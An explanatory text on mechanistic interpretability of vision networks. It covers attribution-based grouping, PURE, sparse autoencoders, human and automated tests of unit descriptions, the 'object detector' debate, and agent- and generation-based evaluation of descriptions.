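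### Grouping the attributed crops

Before looking for new directions, it is worth finding out whether a unit really responds to unrelated things. Pixel attribution can help, because it removes the parts of each photograph that did not affect the unit. The following procedure is adapted from the one in *PURE*:

1. Collect the unit's 100 top images.
2. For each one, draw a heatmap that attributes the highest value in the activation map to pixels. Dreyer and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation.
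3. Smooth the heatmap slightly, scale it so that its highest value is 1, and crop the photograph to the area above a threshold.
4. Pass each crop through a general-purpose image network such as CLIP, which turns it into a list of numbers. Similar pictures should get similar lists.
5. Sort the lists into two groups with *k-means*, a method that places each item in the group with the nearest average.
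6. Compare the average distance between crops in the same group with the average distance between crops in different groups.
7. Look at the crops in each group, and repeat the grouping with three, four and five groups.

Dreyer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, which keeps almost everything that contributed. A higher threshold gives tighter crops but may cut off something needed to activate the unit.

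Step 6 is necessary because k-means always returns the requested number of groups, even when the crops don't form distinct groups. If crops are on average 6 apart within a group and 10 apart between groups, the split is probably real. If the distances are 6 and 6.5, there is probably only one group.

| What the crops show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One group, with different objects but a common form | A form without a name |
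| Several groups with nothing in common | A polysemantic unit |
| Several groups that show one kind of thing | A multifaceted unit |
| One group, showing something other than the photographs' main subjects | The dataset misled us |
| No clear groups and no common form | Part of a spread-out code, or poor heatmaps |

For the turtle-shell unit, we would hope to see crops of shells and fretboards with similar ridges. For unit 55, we would expect one or two groups of animal faces and another of car bodies.

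By this kind of measure, the top images for most of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer form one group, but those for a few hundred units separate clearly into two. Unit 1381 responds to printed letters and orcas, and unit 696 to dogs' faces and horizontal lines or text. But Dreyer and colleagues also show five units chosen at random and describe three of them as polysemantic. If only 300 of the 2,048 were polysemantic, a random sample of five would include three or more only about one time in 40. The number of units counted as polysemantic probably depends a great deal on how clear a split has to be.

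### Where the grouping fails

The procedure fails most seriously on shapes that captions rarely mention. For unit 271, CLIP put images of dogs and windmills in separate groups, although the unit seems to respond to the triangles in both. CLIP learned from captions, which mention dogs and windmills much more often than triangles. The procedure therefore makes this unit look polysemantic, the mistake it was supposed to prevent.

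A drawing is a better test here. If plain triangles activate unit 271 about as strongly as the photographs do, the unit responds to the form the photographs share. A drawing of evenly spaced ridges would test the turtle-shell unit in the same way. As with the grey silhouette of a muzzle, a low activation would be harder to interpret.

The number of groups can also be wrong. Units 141 and 1177 each seem to respond to three things, so dividing their crops into two groups leaves one group mixed. Changing the number of groups would not help with some units that need both a dog and a leash. If the heatmap marks only the dog in some photographs and only the leash in others, the crops make it look as if either one is enough. Occlusion can reveal that the unit needs both.

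Errors in the heatmaps carry over to the crops. If a method marks the main object whichever unit it starts from, the groups will reflect the subjects of the photographs. The photograph of toy animals, for example, gave eight units almost the same map. The procedure also uses only the top images, so it misses anything that activates the unit weakly or is rare in the dataset.

### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

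The method that Dreyer and colleagues propose, also called PURE, avoids comparing the crops by eye or with CLIP. It groups the top images by the lower-level units that activated the unit in each one. For unit $k$ and each unit $i$ in the layer below, it calculates

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

This is gradient times input again, but it stops one layer down instead of continuing to the pixels. Each photograph gets a list of contributions, and k-means groups the lists. With invented numbers for a unit like unit 55, the lists might be:

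| Photograph | Pointed ears | Whiskers | Shiny metal | Wheel arch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 18 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 21 | 12 |

The cat's list is a distance of 5.5 from the fox's and 32 from the car's. PURE would therefore split the unit into two "virtual" units, one for the animals and one for the car. It assigns a new photograph to the group whose average list is closest to the photograph's own.

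The lists can also group things that look different. If the same corner detectors activated unit 271 for both dogs' ears and windmills, the two would have similar lists and stay together. Dreyer and colleagues found that for abstract forms like corners, the lists were often much more similar to each other than CLIP's descriptions of the crops were.

On ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, PURE produced groups that were more distinct, according to CLIP, than those from an earlier method that groups photographs by the activations of all the units in the layer. This was true whether there were two, three, four or five groups. PURE groups photographs by the contributions, which include only what reached the unit. The activations depend on everything in a photograph, so for the unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also changed with the aeroplanes and boats.

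PURE did nearly as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, another general-purpose image network. But all these comparisons used CLIP to evaluate the results, and CLIP is wrong about unit 271. A test with human judges would be more convincing. The results also come from the penultimate layer, and mid-level units may behave differently.

PURE can't distinguish polysemantic units from multifaceted ones. Footballs and golf balls could activate a ball unit through different lower-level units, one for black patches and another for dimples, and PURE would split the unit even though "ball" describes it well. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different to us or what is different to the network. The second seems more useful for explaining how the network works, and it would make sense to report both the split and the common name.

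### Combinations of units

PURE still interprets individual units, but splits each unit's top images into groups. If features are in superposition, we could instead look for the directions that represent them and collect the top images for each direction. An image's score for a direction is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, just as "cat" was $u_1 - u_2$ before negative values were set to zero.

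Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They applied k-means to the activations of 256 units in an early layer and used the average of each cluster as a direction. For each unit and each direction, they measured how similar the top five images were to one another, using a program that roughly imitates human similarity judgments. On average, the top images were more similar for directions than for units.

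They also divided the units into a more coherent half and a less coherent half, and looked for directions in each separately. Directions from the less coherent units were about as coherent as those from the others. This supports the idea that units that make no sense individually can represent something clear together. But k-means groups images with similar activations, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike, so some of the improvement may come from the method itself.

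Colin and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, tested the same idea on people. They took 80 units from 43 layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found a related direction for each. To do this, they collected the 300 images that activated the unit most and arranged the activations in a table $A$, with a row for each image. They then approximated it as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers,

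$$A \approx UW$$

where each row of $W$ is a direction and $U$ records how much of each direction is present in each image. This is *non-negative matrix factorisation*. From the resulting directions, they kept the one that was most often the strongest.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that barely did. The participant then chose which of two further images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed 15,720 answers from the 393 who passed their checks:

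| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Subjects of the two sets matched where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Optimised images shown as well | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes choose correctly without noticing what the unit responds to. For example, if the strongly activating images all showed fish and the others all showed dogs, they only had to recognise fish. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore tried to find weakly activating images that showed similar things to the strongly activating ones, though they think they only partly succeeded. The directions' advantage was larger in this experiment, but the difference between experiments wasn't statistically significant. In all three experiments, the advantage grew with depth in the network.

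The advantage of 4 to 9 percentage points is modest, and people still scored well above chance on single units. The design also somewhat favours the directions, because each one captures only the most common theme among a unit's top images. The test leaves out the other themes, including any that make the unit confusing. Colin and colleagues also caution that choosing the matching image measures a set's visual coherence, and that people can do it without being able to explain what the images share.

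They also set each unit or direction to zero and measured how much the class score fell. The score generally fell more for directions, which suggests that the network relies on them more. But a direction involves many units, so removing it may simply remove more activity.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large set of directions for a whole layer at once. It rewrites the layer's list of activations $x$ as

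$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and, in the standard version, also penalises the total activity of the features:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours a small total.

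In the example with two units, the activations (1, 1) could come from a car or from a cat and books. If every direction has length 1, one "car" feature with an activity of 1.41 reconstructs them exactly, and so do "cat" and "books" with an activity of 1 each. The penalty is lower for the car, 1.41 rather than 2, so the autoencoder uses the "car" feature. This is usually correct if cars are more common than cats beside books, but when the picture shows a cat and books, the autoencoder will make the same mistake as the next layer.

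In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as units on the first five layers of InceptionV1, up to mixed3b. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not classify, separated into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary feature and one for fur.

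Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder's three main features for this unit were one for each curve and a third that responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty $\lambda$, the combined feature weakened and the separate ones grew stronger. This suggests the autoencoder had failed to fully separate the two curves, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these as examples and does not claim to have shown systematically that they are typical.

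Gorton first trained autoencoders on only one branch of mixed3a and of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features were spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the branch with filters of width 5. Early results for mixed4e looked similar. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread across layers. An autoencoder trained on one branch or one layer can therefore miss features, and splitting unit 55 properly may require more than the activations of mixed4e.

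### Are single directions enough?

Autoencoders usually assume that each feature has one direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, dispute this, using the curve detectors as an example. Suppose two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, represent a curve at angle $\theta$. As the curve rotates, the point moves around a circle. A unit with a preferred angle $\theta_k$ could then compute

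$$a_k = \max\big(0,\; \cos\theta\cos\theta_k + \sin\theta\sin\theta_k\big) = \max\big(0,\; \cos(\theta - \theta_k)\big)$$

Its activation rises and falls around the preferred angle, as the real units' activations do. Ten such units would correspond to ten positions on one circle, and the additional curve detectors that Gorton found would correspond to more positions on it. The network would then have no definite number of curve features, because the positions on a circle are continuous.

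Fel and his coauthors report that InceptionV1's curve units read from one continuous structure, though it is more complicated than a circle. They look for such structures by training autoencoders whose features are small *blocks* of directions. Training penalizes the number of active blocks, but an activation can fall anywhere within a block. They also made artificial data by adding together points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The block autoencoders recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Because these data were built to match the assumption behind blocks, the comparison only shows how well the method works when that assumption is right. The result for curve units is better evidence that the assumption is sometimes right.

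A unit that seems multifaceted because it responds to one object at many angles might fit this account well. It's harder to see how a continuous structure could explain a unit that responds to both cats and car bodies, since there is no natural series of things between them.

Even where single directions are appropriate, the features may be hard to describe. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) tested three kinds of autoencoder on three image networks and three datasets. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, and the study examined up to 200 in each of the 27 combinations. The networks were transformers, so the results may not carry over to convolutional ones.

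They divided each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model write a caption for every cell. A language model read the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and wrote a description of what the feature responded to. It then used the description to predict the activations for five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, averaged here over the features in each combination:

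| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features | about 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one by one | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

The autoencoders' reconstructions all accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee features that a short description can predict. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that their score didn't correlate strongly with a separate measure of how similar a feature's images are, or with the usual measures of autoencoder quality.

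The low scores are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they look. The standard version was hardly sparse, with half of its 12,288 features active at once, and even TopK had about 2,500 active. Only matching pursuit, with about 100 active, represented the activations with a small number of features, and it had the highest scores. Captions may also leave out what a feature responds to. A feature for evenly spaced ridges would get a low score if the captions mentioned only turtles and guitars.

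A small survey gives some support to the score. People did the same task as the language model for two features, one for branches and one for water. Their scores for individual images correlated with the model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features are also easy to name, so the survey provides little evidence about the difficult ones.

A description can also score well but omit something the feature responds to. The language model described feature 4762 of one autoencoder, trained on photographs of birds, as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. But one of the captions it had read described blue sky and white clouds, where the activation was 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 6 for a leaf and 5 for a patch of grass. The feature may respond to whatever is behind a bird, or to leaves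 and sky separately, so it needs the same checks as unit 55.

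## Testing a description on new images

A description of a unit is a guess about how it responds to every image, usually based on a few dozen of them. Those images can't test the description because it was written to fit them. If the top images all show dogs on lawns, we need other pictures, such as a dog on a sofa or an empty football pitch, to tell whether "dogs" or "grass" is the better description. We therefore have to test a description on images that weren't used to write it, and predict the unit's response to them before looking it up.

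Some predictions will be right without any description, because people know what photographs look like and can guess what a network might respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines *explanation utility* as a difference:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people predict correctly 80% of the time with an explanation and 65% of the time without one, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. In most experiments on image networks, the explanation was a set of pictures, and participants had to work out what the pictures share.

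### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such test on intermediate units, using InceptionV1. Participants saw strongly and weakly activating reference images and chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, a task similar to the one in the 2024 comparison of single units with learned directions. The references were either photographs or images optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

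| Reference images | Strong and weak references | One strong reference only |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 73% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 65% |

People who saw no references did little better than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline for the optimised images to beat. People were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

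The experiments were small, with 10 participants in the first and 23 in the second, but the second replicated the main result. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This is some evidence that the well-known examples are not very unusual among InceptionV1's units.

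However, the 92% is close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activations to see how well people could do under the best conditions. The photographs therefore usually had different subjects, so participants could sometimes answer by matching the subject, without knowing which part or property of it the unit responds to.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

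In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of the same photograph, so its subject could not serve as a clue. Each copy had a square 90 pixels wide filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. With a photograph of a dog, for example, they had to know which part of the dog, if any, affected the unit's activation.

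The researchers tested InceptionV1 again, this time with 50 online participants for each kind of reference. People who saw no references chose correctly 60% of the time. Those who saw nine optimised images, nine photographs or a mixture of the two scored between 66% and 68%, with no significant differences between the groups. The references therefore raised accuracy by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Two simple rules that ignored the references did nearly as well, since always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area.

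Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The scores may be low partly because some questions had no clear answer. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects, and for some photographs the effects were similar. Scores also varied a great deal from unit to unit. People found one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together easy, but on most units they scored only a little above chance.

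A fourth group saw photographs in which everything was blurred except the 90-pixel square that most affected the unit. These were much like simple heatmaps, with one marked region and no shading. The blurring made no noticeable difference, though it should have helped if people had mainly been struggling to find the relevant part of each reference.

One possible reason is that people can already find what nine photographs share by comparing them. Another is that the marked square, which covered 16% of the picture, was too large to be informative. It could contain a muzzle with its fur and colour, and participants then had to find the same thing in a new, unmarked photograph. The result is a reason not to assume that adding heatmaps to a row of top images improves people's predictions. Heatmaps can still be useful for studying a unit, though. They matter most when the top images suggest the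 wrong feature, such as the animals when the unit responds to the grass behind them, and an average over randomly chosen units could hide a large benefit in a few such cases.

Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with 174 people and the output units of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Images optimised with the *Feature Visualization* method gave no significant improvement over no images, but those made with MACO did help. Hiding the least important parts of the MACO images with the method's attribution mask added no significant benefit. This again suggests that marking the important region helps less than we might expect, although people may understand output units, which have class names, differently from mid-level ones.

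### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task with two different photographs to compare nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and two of the most recent, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were slightly harder. Optimised images helped less than photographs for all nine networks.

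The more important result for top images came from a harder version of the task, which the researchers ran on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart. They kept the same references but asked about less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at that percentile would rank about 500th in a set of 50,000, so it still activates the unit more than almost all the others do. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and it fell almost to chance with optimised images, which the researchers tried only on ResNet-50. The units that people had found easiest were not reliably the easiest in the harder version.

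This test might be unfair if the 500th photograph activated the unit for a different reason from the first nine. The researchers argue that it probably didn't, because the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. But the distribution could also be smooth for a unit like the one that responds to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones. Either way, a description people form from the top nine images often fails to predict the unit's response to images just below them.

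### A score without people

Testing every unit in InceptionV1 in this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Klindt and colleagues had already adapted the task so that a program could do it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a version in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) and checked it closely against people's answers. Their version uses DreamSim, a program trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

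Let $s(q, E^+)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and the strongly activating references, and $s(q, E^-)$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program calculates

$$D(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

for both photographs. If $q^+$ is the one that really activates the unit more, the estimated probability of choosing it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(D(q^+) - D(q^-))}}$$

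where $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is for a given difference. Suppose $D$ is 0.3 for the correct photograph and −0.1 for the other. The difference is 0.4, and with $\alpha = 5$ the probability is 0.88. The unit's *machine interpretability score* is the average over 20 such pairs.

The scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because only about 30 people had judged each unit, even a perfect measure would have had a correlation of only about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. The 236 people tested on these units did best on those with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

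The program does almost as well as possible without forming any description of the unit, so the human task probably measures mostly how similar a unit's top images look. The unit for turtle shells and fretted instruments, for example, might get a low score even if "evenly spaced ridges" predicted its activations perfectly. The score is better for finding units that are easy to recognise than for checking whether a description is correct. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* separately measures how clear the common theme is and whether there are several themes, which at least distinguishes two reasons a unit might be hard to describe.

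The program also allowed much larger comparisons. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the more accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

### Right answers by elimination

Another weakness of the two-photograph task is that people can do better than chance without seeing any strongly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing those references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, while keeping the weakly activating ones. The replacements should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so people should have had to guess. They still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials on ResNet-50, and 53.6% of the time on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

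They could do this by elimination. If several of the weak references show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the answer. The participant has learned that the unit doesn't respond to corn, but not what it does respond to.

This undermines comparisons between networks, because elimination helps more with some than with others. The 2023 study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order. But subtraction is only one way to correct the scores. Suppose that people either understand a unit and always answer correctly, or don't understand it and score at the baseline. The share of trials with real understanding is then

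$$\frac{0.83 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.575 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} = 0.569$$

so the two networks are practically level. It seems safest to conclude that the earlier difference between them means very little.

The automated score has the same weakness, since it also counts similarity to the weak references. The shortcut may also have raised the scores in the 2024 comparison of single units with learned directions, although one of the experiments was designed to prevent this. The shortcut can't explain why people in the 2020 study did better with one photograph than with one optimised image (73% against 65%), because that condition included no weak references.

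### Clicking on the feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people cannot solve by ruling out a wrong option. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The study tested six vision transformers and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, so its scores can't be applied to the channels of a convolutional network, but its tasks could be used on them. For each feature, people saw an image optimised with MACO and nine top images, each with a RISE heatmap.

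A RISE heatmap of the new photograph, which participants don't see, also serves as the answer key for the clicks. If $p$ is the fraction of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same fraction for the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

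Suppose 70% of a heatmap's pixels are below its average, which can happen when a feature is active in a small area. A click on a pixel that ranks above 91% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30, or 0.85. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.40.

To score the descriptions, a CLIP model measured how well each one matched crops from the feature's top images, with about 0.19 expected for a description of some other feature. A second score measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The main results, from 377 participants, were:

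| Network | Click score (%) | Match to images | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are general-purpose networks, and all of them scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but of the six networks, it had the least accurate clicks and the least agreement between people's descriptions. A researcher who feels sure about a unit after looking at its top images should therefore still test the description.

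Using heatmaps both as a hint and as the answer key could make the results circular. If RISE tended to mark the main object regardless of the feature, people would learn to click on the main object, and those clicks would count as correct. Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. Every network's score fell, by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B was still first, but ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. HSIC also works by altering parts of the image, so the two methods may share some errors. Everyone in the study saw heatmaps, so it can't show whether seeing them helped.

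Networks whose features were active in smaller areas had higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. With only six networks, other differences between them could explain the correlation. The scoring rule probably doesn't explain it, because random clicks score lower on concentrated heatmaps than on diffuse ones. Concentrated features may be easier to point to. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units in their 2023 data and found none that was reliable.

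The description scores measure only whether the words suit the top images, not whether they predict the feature's activations. For example, most people would agree that "dogs" describes a unit's top images well, even if the unit responds to fur.

### Is a butterfly unit a butterfly detector?

A description can correctly predict a unit's top images and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* called a unit an object detector if people gave more than 75% of its top 60 images the same label. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that this standard is far too weak.

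AlexNet correctly classified 721,536 ImageNet photographs, of which 1,241 showed monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that most activated unit 1199 in the network's first fully connected layer, 59 showed monarchs. If the threshold is set to include just those 60, the unit's *precision*, the share of images above the threshold that belong to the class, is 59/60, or 98%. Its *recall*, the share of the class that is above the threshold, is 59/1,241, or about 5%. The other 1,182 monarchs were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all.

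A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used *informedness*:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. The best value for this unit was 0.82. At that threshold, they report, over 99% of the images that activated the unit were not monarchs, and they call this the unit's false-alarm rate.

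That figure reflects the rarity of monarchs as much as it reflects the unit's behavior. An informedness of 0.82 could, for example, mean a recall of 92% and a specificity of 90%. The unit would then respond to about 1,140 monarchs and to 10% of the other 720,295 images, or about 72,000, so about 98% of the images above the threshold would not be monarchs. With equal numbers of monarchs and other images, monarchs would make up about 90% of those above the threshold. The false-alarm rate as more usually defined, the share of other images that are above the threshold, would be 10%.

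Bau and colleagues' airplane unit was right 85.6% of the time on an equally weighted test. On the same kind of test, the butterfly unit would score (1 + 0.82)/2, or 91%. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call a detector. The butterfly unit clearly contains information about butterflies. But a single high activation reliably shows that a photograph contains a butterfly only at the very top of the unit's range, and a threshold that high misses 95% of butterflies.

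Gale and colleagues also tested 25 units in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. All 25 responded more strongly to buses on average. The best unit had 58 buses in its top 100 images, nearly 200 times as many as expected by chance. But eight units had no buses in their top 100, including the one whose region overlapped best with labelled buses. "Bus" is probably a poor description of those eight, which may respond to something that buses share with other things, such as rows of windows.

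In another experiment, people looked at 100 optimised images for each unit and said whether the images showed a common object, animal or place. Only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer got a "yes" from at least 80% of people. The share of interpretable units may be higher, because the instructions required a "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, which many mid-level units respond to.

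### Descriptions written by programs

Programs such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect can describe every unit in a network, so an automatic way to test the descriptions is useful. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the usual procedure for language models. A model writes a description from examples that activate a feature, and the description is scored by how well a model can use it to predict activations. The scores for many features are then combined. OpenAI introduced a version with GPT-4 in 2023. A later system, Delphi, cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by having the model predict only whether each example would activate the feature, not how strongly.

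Chiaburu and colleagues followed this procedure for image features. In their published examples, the same language model, Gemma 4 12B, wrote the description and made the predictions. An ambiguous phrase could then score well because the model used it in the same sense both times, although a person might read it differently. The model's description can also fail to account for some of the evidence. The instructions classed an activation above 5 as high, so the "green vegetation" description should also have covered the patch of sky.

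An *agent* can go further by running its own experiments. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* cites MAIA, which combines software tools to run repeated experiments on units in image networks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a similar agent for parts of a language model, built on Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, it does the following:

1. It analyses the results of the previous experiments.
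2. It writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each.

The agent stops when it settles on a final hypothesis. For a unit whose top images show dogs' muzzles, the agent might start with the hypotheses "muzzles", "fur" and "brown things", test them on photographs of short-haired dogs and brown cushions, and drop those that fail. It could try many more edits than a person would have the patience for. But because the agent chooses its own evidence and decides when it has enough, its final description still needs to be tested on images it never saw.

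Experiments on a network don't necessarily test a description either. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* notes that many of them show which parts of an image or which units a prediction depends on, without checking whether the description fits the unit. For example, setting a unit to zero can show that it helps the network recognise dogs, but the unit could do that by responding to fur, muzzles or leashes.

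### Generating images from a description

One direct test of a description is to give it to an image generator and measure how the unit responds to the generated images. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied this test to neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, 438 in V1, an early visual area, and 205 in V4, a mid-level one. They used a neural network trained on recordings from each area to predict how the neurons would respond to new images. The method should therefore also work for a unit in a convolutional network, where we can measure the activation directly.

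For each neuron, the researchers found the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted responses. A language model captioned the photographs in detail and condensed the captions into a short description. It then wrote several prompts based on the description, and an image generator turned them into new pictures. A description like "a glossy, eye-like shape" doesn't specify where the shape should be or how large, so a program shifted, rotated and resized each picture to find the arrangement with the highest predicted response.

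| V4 neurons whose best picture exceeded | Generated from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of natural images | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| 99% of natural images | 84.4% | 0.0% |

The program adjusted the random photographs in the same way, so the adjustment alone doesn't explain the difference. Descriptions of what suppressed a neuron also worked well in V4, where the lowest predicted response fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the neurons tested, compared with 56.6% in V1. V1 neurons respond to things like the angle and spacing of fine lines, which are hard to specify in words, and the same could be true of units in a network's early layers.

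These results count only the best picture for each neuron, and the responses are the model's predictions, not new recordings from monkeys. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would also be a stricter test than random photographs, because a detailed, high-contrast picture might activate many neurons whatever it shows.

Even if a neuron responds to every image generated from its description, this shows only that images matching the description are enough to activate it. One neuron, for example, responded to eye-like shapes on backgrounds of various colours, but the generated images didn't fully reflect that variety. A wrong description can also pass the test. A fur unit labelled "dog" would respond to almost every generated dog, so to catch the mistake we would have to generate images of a hairless dog and a furry cushion.
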